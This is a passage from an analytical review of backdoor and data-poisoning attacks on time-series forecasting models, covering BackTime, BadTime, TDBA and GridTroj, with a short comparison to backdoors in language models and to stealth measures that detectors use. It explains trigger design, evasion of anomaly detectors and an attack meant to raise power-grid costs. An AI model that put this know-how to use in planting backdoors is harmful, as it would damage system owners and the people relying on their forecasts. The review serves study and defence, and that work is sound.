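where $g_c$ and $p_c$ are lists of small offsets that give the trigger and the pattern their shapes. Suppose that a road sensor counts 200 vehicles just before the trigger, and that its counts have a standard deviation of 100. BackTime caps the trigger's offsets at 0.2 standard deviations and the pattern's at 0.4. The false counts would then lie between 180 and 220 during the trigger and between 160 and 240 during the pattern. The pattern needs a cap too, because it becomes part of the training data and someone may inspect it.

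Once the victim has trained the model, the attacker only has to insert the trigger to make the model predict the target pattern. The attacker has to do this in a live stream, so Lin and colleagues require the trigger to depend only on earlier readings.

Two averages measure the outcome. If $\tilde X_{t,h}$ is a history that contains the trigger, then

$$\text{MAE}_C = \text{mean}\,\big|f_\theta(X_{t,h}) - X_{t,f}\big|, \qquad \text{MAE}_A = \text{mean}\,\big|f_\theta(\tilde X_{t,h}) - (b+p)\big|$$

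The clean error is the average distance between the forecast and the true future when there is no trigger. The attack error is the average distance between the forecast and the target pattern when there is one. A low attack error shows the attack works only if it is lower than the error of a model with no backdoor, since a forecast can be near the target pattern by accident. BackTime's pattern never moves more than 0.4 standard deviations from $b$, so a model with no backdoor that repeated $b$ would have an attack error below 0.4 standard deviations.

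### How BackTime builds its triggers

In BackTime, the attacker can poison data but doesn't know the victim's model. The attacker chooses which channels to attack (30% of them in the main experiments), and the method determines when to attack and what the triggers look like.

To find out which time steps are easiest to poison, Lin and colleagues first trained a model on unpoisoned data from PEMS03, a dataset of traffic counts from 358 sensors on Californian highways. They sorted the time steps into ten groups by the model's forecast error. They then poisoned one group at a time with a weak static trigger and trained a new model each time. The attack worked best in the groups with the highest error, so BackTime poisons the 3% of time steps where the error is highest. This resembles the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues, who made images harder to recognise so that the network would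 rely on the trigger, except that BackTime selects time steps that are already hard to forecast from the history.

The next step is to measure which of the attacked channels behave alike, because a trigger that works on one road sensor will probably work on a similar one. BackTime converts the full history of each channel into frequencies and keeps the 200 lowest, $z_i$, which capture trends and daily cycles. A small neural network turns these into a vector, and the similarity between two channels is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

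$$A_{ij} = \cos\big(\text{MLP}(z_i),\, \text{MLP}(z_j)\big)$$

The matrix $A$ defines a graph in which similar channels have strong links. A graph convolutional network, which combines each channel's data with that of the channels linked to it, then acts as the trigger generator. It takes the six readings before the trigger begins and outputs four raw values per channel, $\hat g$. BackTime squeezes these into the permitted range:

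$$g = \Delta \tanh(\hat g), \qquad \Delta = 0.2 \text{ standard deviations}$$

Lin and colleagues added this hard limit because the generator kept making its triggers larger, and they found it difficult to restrain the generator with a penalty alone. They do use a penalty to push the sum of each channel's four offsets towards zero, so that the trigger fluctuates like measurement noise instead of drifting in one direction.

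The best trigger depends on the victim's model, which in turn depends on the triggers in its training data. Lin and colleagues write this as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_g \sum_t \beta(t)\,\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde X_{t,h}),\,\tilde X_{t,f}\big), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde X_{t,h}),\,\tilde X_{t,f}\big)$$

where $\tilde X$ is the poisoned series and $\beta(t)$ is a weight for each window. Solving this exactly would mean training a new model for every candidate trigger. BackTime instead trains a surrogate model on clean data until it forecasts reasonably well, then alternates between two updates. It trains the surrogate for a while on the series with the current triggers in it. Then it holds the surrogate fixed and adjusts the generator so that the surrogate's forecasts move towards the target pattern. When this ends, the attacker writes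 the final triggers into the data and releases the dataset.

### Windows that contain only part of the attack

The weight $\beta(t)$ is needed because practitioners cut the series into windows without regard to where the trigger is. A window may contain half the trigger, or the end of the target pattern and nothing else. Lin and colleagues assume that the backdoor activates only when the history contains the whole trigger, and they weight such windows by how much of the pattern is still in the future:

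$$\beta(t) = \eta\!\left(\frac{\text{pattern steps in the future}}{m}\right) \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the history contains all } k \text{ trigger steps} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In their experiments, a window has 12 steps of history and 12 of future, the trigger lasts 4 steps and the pattern 7. Say the pattern begins at time $t_0$, so the trigger fills the four steps before it. The whole trigger is in the history of nine windows, starting with the one whose forecast begins at $t_0$:

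| Start of forecast | $t_0$ | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 | +6 | +7 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern steps in the future | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight | 1 | 6/7 | 5/7 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues call $\eta$ a decreasing function but give it the values $\eta(0)=0$ and $\eta(1)=1$, which a decreasing function cannot satisfy. The function they use, $\eta(x)=x$, is increasing. The weight decreases only as the start of the forecast moves past $t_0$ and the pattern passes into the history.

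These weights affect only the generator. The victim trains on every window equally, including 11 that begin before $t_0$, where the future contains some or all of the pattern but the history lacks the complete trigger. In eight of the 11, the history contains no trigger. Training on those windows teaches the model to predict the pattern without the trigger, which works against the backdoor. Poisoning an image doesn't have this side effect, because each image is a separate training example.

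### BackTime's results

Lin and colleagues compared BackTime with three simpler ways to make a trigger. Random uses a fixed trigger of random values within BackTime's cap. Inverse trains a model to forecast backwards, feeds it the target pattern and uses the "past" it produces as the trigger. Manhattan finds the stretch of real data most similar to the target pattern and copies the readings that came before it. Triggers from the last two may exceed the cap, which gives them an advantage.

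The table shows averages over three forecasting models, TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer. The three PEMS datasets contain traffic counts at five-minute intervals, so each forecast covers an hour. ETTm1 contains readings from electricity transformers.

| Dataset | Clean error, untampered | Clean error, BackTime | Attack error, untampered | Attack error, Random | Attack error, Inverse | Attack error, Manhattan | Attack error, BackTime |
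|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 21.07 | 21.85 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 | 30.95 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 30.39 | 24.47 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 65.56 | 73.88 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.53 | 1.82 | 1.41 |

BackTime cut the attack error by 44% to 84% compared with an untampered model, but much of that reduction doesn't require its trigger generator. On PEMS03, the random static trigger achieved three quarters of BackTime's reduction, and on PEMS04 the Inverse trigger matched BackTime exactly.

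Results differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. On PEMS03, the random trigger had no effect on TimesNet (an attack error of 29.30, against 28.63 for the untampered model), while BackTime reduced the error to 20.83. On PEMS04, BackTime again did best on TimesNet, but a baseline beat it on each of the other two models. The random trigger had an attack error of 16.67 on FEDformer, far below BackTime's 25.92, even though Lin and colleagues had trained the generator with FEDformer as the surrogate. Their full results contradict their claim that BackTime beat every baseline on every model for this dataset. The generator seems most useful against models that don't respond to simple triggers.

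The comparison with the untampered model is also flawed because, in the main results, Lin and colleagues tested that model on inputs without the trigger. Its attack error therefore doesn't show how the trigger affects a model with no backdoor. The trigger replaces the last 20 minutes of traffic data with values close to a single reading, which might flatten any model's forecast and bring it closer to a target pattern built on the same reading. They did include this control when choosing which time steps to poison, by giving the untampered model the poisoned windows.

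BackTime did little visible harm to clean forecasts, although the baseline is unsteady. Clean error on Weather fell by a third after poisoning, and it is hard to see why false data would improve forecasts that much. On PEMS04, FEDformer's clean error was 28.83 without poisoning and between 17.95 and 21.51 in its four poisoned versions. The untampered runs probably went badly by chance.

Most of these results use a cone-shaped target pattern. BackTime also had the lowest attack error on PEMS03 for two other patterns, a rising curve and one that rises and then falls, with TimesNet as the victim model. The attack still worked when Lin and colleagues halved the share of poisoned time steps to 1.5%. As they attacked more channels, the results improved at first and then got worse, which they attribute to the growing difficulty of learning how the channels relate.

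### Forecasts hundreds of steps ahead

A 12-step forecast is short, and many practitioners want hundreds of steps. *BadTime* argues that longer forecasts are harder to attack because a brief trigger's influence fades over a long horizon and the attacker's target values are a very small share of what the model predicts. In the default set-up, the target pattern occupies 52 of 96 future steps, in one channel, in a tenth of the training windows. With seven channels, that is less than 1% of the values in an ordinary training loss.

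The BadTime attacker trains the model for the victim, and can therefore edit each window separately. One window can have a false future while the overlapping windows keep the true one, so the conflicting windows that BackTime creates don't arise. The attack has five steps:

1. Choose the windows to poison. In 30% of them, the true future already resembles the target pattern, and in the other 70% it differs from the pattern as much as possible.
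2. Choose the channels that will carry the trigger. A graph attention network, which weighs how much each channel contributes to the others, ranks them by their influence on the target channel.
3. For each of these channels, find the delay at which its past correlates most strongly with the target channel, and place the trigger that many steps before the end of the history.
4. Find the moment when the target channel came closest to the target pattern, and use what the chosen channels did beforehand as the first version of the trigger.
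5. Train the model and adjust the trigger in turn.

The fifth step uses separate losses for clean windows, for the target channel in poisoned windows and for the other channels in poisoned windows:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{others}}$$

Each loss is an average over its own group of values, so the attacker can use $\alpha$ to set the target pattern's weight no matter how rare the pattern is in the data. The last term keeps forecasts for the other channels accurate. The finished trigger is static and, by default, replaces 14 consecutive readings in each of two channels.

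Across seven datasets and six forecasting models, BadTime had an average attack error of 0.288 for forecasts of 96 steps, compared with 0.673 for BackTime and about 0.72 for untampered models. It had the lowest error in all 42 combinations of dataset and model, and its clean error was only 0.7% higher than without an attack. BackTime hardly worked, but it was designed to poison a dataset for a model that someone else would train, while a BadTime attacker controls the training itself.

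The results for longer forecasts come from one model, TimesNet, on one dataset, ETTh1, which contains hourly readings from an electricity transformer. The table gives the attack error at each forecast length.

| Steps forecast | Untampered | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

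At 720 steps, the target pattern lasts 396 hours, or more than 16 days, and two 14-hour stretches of false readings are enough to move the forecast towards it. The forecast follows the pattern only partially, since the attack error is still more than half that of an untampered model. Some of this is ordinary forecasting error, because the attack error also covers the steps after the pattern ends, where the model is supposed to predict the true future. *BadTime* describes the move from 12 steps to 720 as a sixtyfold improvement, which is fair for the lengths tested but not for how closely the forecasts follow the pattern.

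An ablation study on ETTh1 removed one part of the attack at a time. Its figures are averages over three runs, so the value for the full attack differs slightly from the one above.

| Version | Attack error |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 0.312 |
| Windows chosen at random | 0.408 |
| Trigger at the end of the history | 0.445 |
| Initial trigger, never adjusted | 0.502 |
| Random trigger, never adjusted | 0.525 |
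| Ordinary training loss | 0.561 |
| Channels chosen at random | 0.589 |

The choice of channels seems to matter most, and *BadTime* presents this as support for spreading the trigger over channels that influence the target. But the ranking in the second step usually selects the target channel, and two channels picked at random from seven would include it only two times in seven. The random version may have done badly mainly because it left out the target channel. The attack error was 0.363 with the trigger in one channel, presumably the target, and 0.336 with it in two. That gap is about as large as the variation between runs, and the attack got weaker with three or more channels.

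The evidence for mixing two kinds of window is also weak. Poisoning only the windows least like the target pattern gave 0.333, and an even mix gave 0.300, again a difference close to the variation between runs. The evidence that the trigger's timing matters is stronger. Moving the trigger from the estimated delays to the end of the history, where BackTime puts it, raised the attack error by more than 40%.

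### Delays that differ between channels

In both attacks described so far, the target pattern begins at the start of the forecast, in every attacked channel at once. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Immediate Activation* that an attacker may want more control over timing. In their example, an attacker inserts a trigger at about 18:00 to worsen the evening traffic. The attacker wants the false forecasts to take effect after half an hour for the side roads, to block the detours, after an hour for the main highway, and after two and a half hours for roads near metro stations.

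Their attack, TDBA (temporally decoupled backdoor attack), gives each attacked channel $s$ its own delay $d_s$ and writes the pattern into the training data that many steps after the trigger. The trigger has to tell the model which delay applies. The generator therefore receives a map of the intended starting positions, with a smooth bump for each channel:

$$Q[j,s] = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(j-d_s)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

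Here $j$ is a position in the forecast, $\sigma$ is one step, and $Z$ makes the values for each channel add up to 1. The main version of TDBA adds this map to a simplified form of BackTime's generator:

$$\hat g = A\,X^\top W + A\,Q^\top W_Q$$

where $X$ contains the readings before the trigger, $A$ is the graph of similar channels, and $W$ and $W_Q$ are learned. Changing $Q$ changes the trigger, so one generator can produce triggers for many combinations of delays.

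A delay also changes how much of the pattern each window contains. With a delay of five steps, the first six of the nine windows that contain the whole trigger have the entire pattern in their future, and the last three have six, five and four of its steps there. Under BackTime's rule, a late pattern would therefore get more total weight than an immediate one. Liu and colleagues multiply the weight by $e^{-\lambda d_s}$, which favours early patterns.

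They tested the attack with the same window, trigger and pattern lengths as Lin and colleagues. A seven-step pattern in a 12-step forecast can start at most five steps late. On the traffic data, that is 25 minutes, much less than the two-and-a-half-hour delay in their example.

The second version of TDBA builds the trigger with a model that forecasts backwards, as the Inverse baseline does. The table gives the attack error for both, averaged over the same three forecasting models and measured only at the steps and channels where the pattern should appear.

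| Dataset | Random | Manhattan | BackTime | TDBA, graph version | TDBA, backward version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 13.42 | 7.39 | 23.22 | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| PEMS03 | 23.26 | 18.61 | 22.04 | 17.21 | 19.72 |
| PEMS04 | 32.04 | 38.54 | 30.75 | 27.85 | 27.40 |
| PEMS08 | 27.33 | 32.58 | 25.10 | 17.52 | 17.79 |
| ETTh1 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 2.74 | 2.90 | 2.22 |

Either the backward or the graph version had the lowest attack error on every dataset, but the size of the advantage varied. On PEMS03, copying real readings with the Manhattan method did better than the backward version and nearly as well as the graph version. The test design also put BackTime at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues trained a separate BackTime generator for each delay, with the same delay in every channel, and then tested it on patterns with random delays that were not available to it.

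The backward version may not be usable in a live attack. Liu and colleagues define its input as the whole future window with the pattern written in. Five of the 12 steps in that window are true future readings, which an attacker wouldn't have when inserting the trigger. This breaks the rule that Lin and colleagues set for forecasting attacks, so the graph version's results are the safer guide to what an attacker could achieve.

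Removing the position map from the graph version of TDBA raised its attack error from 16.94 to 30.64 with Autoformer as the victim. This shows that the generator uses the map, but 30.64 is suspiciously high. On what appears to be the same test, BackTime's generator, which has no position map, had an attack error of 18.28, and the random static trigger had 25.79. TDBA without its map should perform about as well as BackTime, so the ablation probably exaggerates how much the map contributes.

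### An attack aimed at the power grid

All of these attackers choose a simple curve in advance and try to make the model predict it. *Mind the Intention* argues that this overlooks the purpose of an attack, because a forecast does harm only through the decisions people or programs base on it. A small error at the wrong moment can do more harm than a large one at a quiet time.

The GridTroj attack targets operators of local electricity networks. These operators forecast solar and wind output for the next day, and an optimisation program uses the forecast to schedule batteries, purchases from the main grid and electric car charging. The attacker looks for a false forecast that maximises $J$, the cost of running the network.

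To choose the timing, GridTroj first divides the forecast into segments, scales each one by up to 30% and selects the segment where this raises $J$ most. It then searches the historical data for real stretches that would be costly if they appeared in the forecast, and slightly modifies the most costly one to increase the damage while keeping the curve physically plausible. It selects channels one at a time, each time adding the one that raises the cost most. Three of the seven channels were enough in the experiments, and a fourth added nothing.

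The attack places the trigger where an untampered model's attention is highest when it forecasts the target period. Electricity data repeats from day to day, so there can be several such places. With three days of history, one trigger produced a cost gap of 0.235, and three triggers, usually one per day, produced 0.278. The generator also receives a position map similar to TDBA's. During training, a small extra network estimates how much less damage the attack does when the forecast misses the target curve, so that the generator's training prioritizes the errors that reduce the damage most.

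The experiments ran on simulated networks with 13, 33, 69 and 123 connection points. The first task was to control voltage, the second was to buy and store electricity cheaply, and the third combined both with car charging. The table shows the average cost gap, which is the cost above what an operator with a perfect forecast would have paid, divided by that ideal cost.

| Task | Untampered | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj | GridTroj without damage-based planning |
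|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 0.110 | 0.462 | 0.599 | 0.873 | 0.522 |
| Buying and storing electricity | 0.013 | 0.133 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.136 |
| Both, with car charging | 0.031 | 0.172 | 0.199 | 0.278 | 0.177 |

In the combined task, GridTroj made running the network about 28% more expensive than the ideal, while an ordinary forecast added about 3%. BackTime and BadTime were not designed to raise costs, so it is unsurprising that GridTroj raised them more. In the last column, GridTroj without its planning stage did only slightly better than BackTime, so most of its advantage comes from choosing a harmful target. The simple curves used by the other two attacks still left costs 13% to 60% above the ideal, compared with 1% to 11% for an untampered model. An attacker who knows little about a grid could therefore still do considerable damage.

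On one simulated day, the triggered model predicted too much solar power, so the schedule left too little energy in the batteries. The network then had to buy electricity at peak prices and cut back on charging cars. The voltage settings didn't change. When the network couldn't cut back on charging, the optimisation program found no workable plan.

*Mind the Intention* describes an attacker who can see the forecasts and the resulting decisions but doesn't know the model's design or how the victim trains it. However, the published algorithm trains the forecasting model together with the trigger generator, gives extra weight to poisoned examples that are hard for the model to learn, and outputs a backdoored model, so the main results appear to assume that the attacker controls training. The paper also concludes that backdoors generally do more damage than evasion attacks, but it tested the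 evasion attack on an LSTM and the backdoors on PatchTST, a newer and more accurate model, so the difference in damage may be due to the models rather than the attacks.

### Which of these features are special to forecasting

Lin and colleagues tabulate the features that distinguish attacks on multivariate forecasting from earlier backdoor attacks. The target is a sequence, the attacker has to limit its size, and windows may contain only part of the trigger or the target. The attacker must create the trigger before the readings it replaces exist, people find the data hard to read, and the channels depend on each other. According to the table, attacks on images and text have none of these features. But the rows for images and text cover only classifiers, so the table compares different tasks as well as different kinds of data.

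Backdoors in language models that generate text share several features with those in forecasting models. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted makes the model write a passage of gibberish, so its target is also a sequence. The poisoned documents contain that passage, and anyone who screens the data could find it, so an attacker who wants to avoid detection has to consider how noticeable both the trigger and the target are.

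Partial targets occur in text too. In the BackTime window that starts three steps after $t_0$, the first three steps of the pattern are already in the history, and the model learns to continue with the other four. A language model learns the attacker's passage from a poisoned document in the same way, one token at a time. But forecasting windows overlap, so they repeat the same false readings many times, sometimes without the trigger before them. In a document, the trigger normally comes first whenever the model predicts part of the passage, unless the developer happens to split the text between the trigger and the passage.

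Attackers have to prepare a trigger in advance when they target a live stream, whatever the model's task is. Attackers of brain-computer interfaces faced the same limit with a classifier and got around it with static pulses. BadTime's static trigger also requires no knowledge of current readings, although the attacker has to insert its parts at the right moments. The limit doesn't apply if the forecasting program reads its history from a database that the attacker can edit beforehand.

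A forecasting model's inputs are correlated, as are neighbouring pixels and the words in a sentence. Its output is more unusual than a classifier's single label, because it contains a separate forecast for every channel and the attacker must control some of them without disturbing the rest. Attacks that insert a phrase into an otherwise accurate image description are more similar to forecasting attacks, because the attacker also wants most of the output to stay correct.

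A forecast consists of numbers, a difference that the table leaves out but that matters a great deal to the attacks described here. An attacker can raise or lower the target pattern slightly until it looks normal or does more damage, and can use gradients to do so. GridTroj relies on this when it slightly modifies a real stretch of solar output. Text can't be adjusted as finely, because any change replaces whole words.

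## What stealth means for each kind of data

Whether a trigger or a target pattern looks normal depends on who is looking and what they are looking at. Papers on backdoors use "stealth" for at least three properties, and an attack can have one without the others.

| Property | Requirement | Who or what the attacker has to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Input stealth | An input that contains the trigger looks ordinary | People and programs that screen training data or monitor live inputs |
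| Label stealth | An altered training example seems to have the right label | People who check labels, and programs that search for mislabelled examples |
| Behavioural stealth | The model works normally when the trigger is absent | The owner who tests the model and the people who use it |

How much each property matters depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who controls training doesn't need label stealth, because the victim never sees the poisoned data. An attacker who can only poison data needs all three properties, since the victim may inspect the dataset by eye or with a program, as Jiang and colleagues point out.

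Papers can mean different things when they call an attack stealthy. Huang and colleagues consider a backdoor stealthy if the model remains highly accurate on clean data, which is a test of the model's behaviour. Lin and colleagues call BackTime stealthy because anomaly detectors don't find the altered readings, so they are judging the inputs.

Label stealth depends on how easily someone can check the label. Wrong labels are easy to spot on photographs, so image attackers developed clean-label poisoning. Checking the label on a heart trace takes a cardiologist. In Meng and colleagues' recordings of imagined movement, the label is the movement the experimenters asked for, which a reader would struggle to confirm from the trace. In forecasting, a false "label" only has to look like a plausible continuation of the series, so label stealth becomes part of input stealth.

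### Scores for images

The simplest way to keep a trigger faint is to limit the change to each pixel value:

$$\|G(x)-x\|_\infty = \max_i |G(x)_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

A small $\varepsilon$ guarantees that no pixel changes much, but people don't necessarily notice larger changes. Li and colleagues' sample-specific noise, for instance, changed some pixels a lot but still looked natural to the researchers.

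Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, measures the total change instead. It uses the mean squared error (MSE) over all the pixel values:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means that the altered image is closer to the original. PSNR does not depend on where the change is. Changing every value by 5 levels gives an MSE of 25 and a PSNR of 34 dB, and the change would be almost invisible. Changing one value in a hundred by 50 levels gives the same PSNR, but the change could be a bright spot in a corner.

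Two other scores are designed to be closer to human vision. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and arrangement of light and dark in each small region of the two images, then averages the results. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a network trained on photographs and measures the distance between the network's internal features, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Identical images score 1 on SSIM and 0 on LPIPS.

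Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, computed these scores for ten attacks. The table gives some of their results on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. BppAttack makes its trigger by reducing the number of colour levels in the picture.

| Trigger | Largest change to a value (% of range) | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 87.9 | 26.0 | 0.981 | 0.015 |
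| Blended image | 19.8 | 20.0 | 0.697 | 0.203 |
| WaNet warp | 19.0 | 33.3 | 0.981 | 0.014 |
| BppAttack | 2.0 | 40.6 | 0.983 | 0.002 |
| Narcissus, training images | 6.3 | 24.2 | 0.861 | 0.113 |
| Narcissus, test images | 18.8 | 15.0 | 0.615 | 0.428 |

The patch and the warp have the same SSIM and almost the same LPIPS, but people in Nguyen and Tran's test missed warped images far more often than patched ones. The comparison is rough because the scores and the human test come from experiments on different pictures. A plausible reason for the disagreement is that SSIM and LPIPS average over the whole picture, and a patch leaves nearly all of it unchanged, while a person looking for tampering quickly notices the part that doesn't belong.

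Image size affects the scores too. DFBA, an attack that modifies a model directly, uses a trigger with a fixed number of pixels. Its PSNR rises from 25.3 on CIFAR-10's small images to 33.1 on Imagenette's larger ones, because the trigger covers a smaller share of the image.

An image trigger's measured stealth also depends on whether researchers measure training or test images. Narcissus makes its trigger three times as strong at test time as in the training data, so it looks much stealthier to someone screening the dataset than to someone watching live inputs. Chen and colleagues also made their faint glasses trigger stronger at test time. Tajalli and colleagues recommend that researchers state the image size, the trigger settings and whether they measured training or test images.

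### Scores for text

With text, researchers mostly score how natural the altered passage reads. The usual measure is perplexity, which a separate language model computes from the probability $p$ that it gives to each of the $n$ words:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A defender who screens by perplexity will find rare tokens more easily in short texts. If an attacker inserts a token such as "cf", with a probability of one in a million under the language model, into a 20-word sentence with a perplexity of 50, the perplexity rises to about 80, assuming the probabilities of the other words stay the same. In a 200-word review with the same initial perplexity, the token raises it only to about 53.

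Text that raises perplexity only slightly can still look out of place to human readers. In an inserted sentence such as "My cousin collects old maps," every word is easy to predict once the sentence has started, so it should raise perplexity less than a string of nonsense. But in the test by Qi and colleagues, people found inserted sentences more easily than inserted words. They can tell that a remark about maps is unrelated to the surrounding text.

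A program that counts grammar errors would also accept the sentence about maps. The count is useful only when compared with the count for clean text from the same source, because film reviews and tweets already contain many mistakes.

For triggers that paraphrase a sentence, researchers can also check whether the meaning survives by converting the original and altered versions into vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them. But sentences on the same topic tend to get similar vectors, so a high similarity score doesn't guarantee label stealth. For example, "The soup was good" and "The soup was not good" share nearly all their words but need opposite labels. A style trigger, such as rewriting a film review in biblical language, may keep the meaning but still make the text look very odd.

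Human ratings avoid these problems, but their results depend on the raters' task. Qi and colleagues told people that a machine had altered some of the sentences, which makes people more alert than someone skimming a dataset. But raters who judge sentences one at a time can miss repetition. A hundred reviews that all mention a cousin's maps would look suspicious together, even if each seemed harmless alone. Perplexity, grammar and similarity scores also miss this repetition because they are calculated separately for each text.

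### Scores for time series

Attackers can make small changes to a series, as they can to an image, and they usually cap the change to any one reading. TSBA caps the trigger at 10% of the series' range, while BackTime caps it at 0.2 standard deviations. The two caps are similar for a smooth wave, whose range is about 2.8 standard deviations, since 10% of that is 0.28. A heart trace is nearly flat between tall spikes, so its range may be many standard deviations. A change of 10% of that range can be as large as the small waves between the spikes, which cardiologists also read.

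A cap gives only the largest change allowed. To measure the typical change, Jiang and colleagues use the root mean square (RMS) of the trigger $g$, as a share of the series' range:

$$\text{RMS} = \frac{1}{\max x - \min x}\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t^2}$$

TSBA's triggers averaged 2.1% over 13 datasets, compared with 10% for the mains noise. On seven of the eight single-channel datasets, the figure was between 0.8% and 2.1%. The other six datasets must then average about 2.9%. Five of those six have several channels, so the generator may have needed larger changes for multichannel data. The TSBA figures come from the version of the attack in which the attacker controls training.

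RMS has the same weakness as PSNR, since it doesn't reflect the shape of a change. Jiang and colleagues point out that the mains noise adds a suspicious sawtooth to the whole signal and the fixed segment creates a block of sharp jumps, while TSBA's triggers are smooth. They claim human inspectors can't detect TSBA and support this with plots in which a series and its frequency spectrum look almost the same before and after the attack.

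A change that is hard to see in a waveform can be obvious in its frequency spectrum, so Huang and colleagues penalise the size of FreqBack's trigger in both. The two penalties are nearly the same, because by Parseval's theorem a series and its spectrum have the same total energy, apart from a constant factor. A trigger that is small in one is therefore small in the other. Neither penalty prevents most of the trigger's energy from being concentrated at a single frequency, where it would stand out as a spike.

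### The case for letting detectors judge

Lin and colleagues argue that people shouldn't be the judges of stealth in time series at all. Their argument has five steps:

1. Reading a time series often takes specialist knowledge.
2. People therefore find alterations in a series harder to spot than alterations in an image or a text.
3. Human judgement is therefore unreliable as a test of stealth.
4. A trigger that isn't stealthy differs significantly from the original data, so an anomaly detector can find it.
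5. Anomaly detectors should therefore judge stealth.

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and gives a high score to anything that doesn't fit. Lin and colleagues trained two detectors, USAD and GDN, on the clean test portion of each dataset and ran them on the poisoned training portion. USAD learns to compress and rebuild normal stretches of data, and flags the stretches it rebuilds badly. GDN learns which channels are related, predicts each one from the recent history of the others, and flags readings far from the prediction.

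They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned item a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Dataset | AUC, GDN | AUC, USAD |
|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 0.545 | 0.515 |
| PEMS04 | 0.527 | 0.518 |
| PEMS08 | 0.533 | 0.498 |
| Weather | 0.645 | 0.539 |
| ETTm1 | 0.537 | 0.528 |

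Lin and colleagues conclude that the detectors do little better than guessing, which is fair except perhaps for GDN on Weather. Liu and colleagues tested TDBA in a similar way on the three traffic datasets and also found USAD no better than guessing. Their result adds little evidence about what other detectors could find, because they used one of the same detectors on the same kind of data.

### A second test of BackTime

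*BadTime* retests BackTime with the same two detectors, but on 96-step forecasts. This time the detectors were trained on clean data recorded before the test period. On three datasets of electricity transformer readings (ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm1), both detectors had an average AUC between 0.60 and 0.80 against BackTime.

The next table gives USAD's results, averaged over six forecasting models. "Caught" is the share of altered data that USAD flags when its threshold is set to flag 5% of clean data, so flagging data at random would also catch 5%. The control is a crude alteration that shifts readings by three standard deviations.

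| Dataset | BackTime, AUC | BackTime, caught (%) | BadTime, AUC | BadTime, caught (%) | Control, AUC | Control, caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.638 | 9.8 | 0.505 | 5.2 | 0.884 | 38.2 |
| ETTh2 | 0.701 | 8.5 | 0.482 | 4.5 | 0.941 | 46.1 |
| ETTm1 | 0.630 | 10.8 | 0.581 | 8.0 | 0.762 | 25.4 |
| ETTm2 | 0.434 | 4.8 | 0.440 | 4.9 | 0.921 | 44.7 |
| Weather | 0.541 | 6.1 | 0.539 | 6.0 | 0.633 | 20.5 |
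| Exchange | 0.456 | 0.0 | 0.487 | 5.6 | 0.835 | 57.3 |

On the ETTm1 dataset, the USAD detector's AUC against BackTime was 0.528 in the original test and 0.630 in the new one, so how stealthy the attack looks depends on the test. The new result doesn't simply correct the original, because the new test gave BackTime the target pattern from the BadTime experiments. That pattern lasts 52 steps by default instead of seven, which gives a detector more to find.

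The comparison between the two attacks also favours BadTime. *BadTime* ran the detectors on BackTime's whole poisoned series, which includes the target pattern, but only on BadTime's triggered inputs. It justifies this by the attacker's access, since a BadTime victim never sees the poisoned training data. This reasonably measures what each victim could notice, but it doesn't show that BadTime's triggers are better disguised than BackTime's.

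Even an AUC of 0.63 is of limited use to a defender. If 300 of a dataset's 10,000 windows were poisoned, USAD would flag about 32 of them, along with 485 clean windows, at the rate measured on ETTm1. A defender who checked all of these more than 500 alarms would still miss nearly 90% of the poisoned windows.

*BadTime* describes the detectors as sensitive because they detect the control, but at this threshold USAD misses between 43% and 80% of alterations as large as three standard deviations. BackTime's original cap on the trigger is one-fifteenth of that size. When a detector misses so many large alterations, its failure to detect a subtle one doesn't establish that the subtle one is undetectable.

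### Objections to the argument

The argument for detectors depends on its fourth step, that a detector will find every alteration that stands out. USAD's misses on the control show that this is false for at least one detector. Tajalli and colleagues make the same point about images, where an attack can evade a particular defence and still leave a trace. A detector built to find sudden spikes may also miss an unusually calm stretch. BackTime may create such stretches, because it replaces several readings with values close to one earlier reading. On ETTm2 and Exchange, USAD's AUC against BackTime was below 0.5, which means that it rated the poisoned data as slightly more normal than the clean data.

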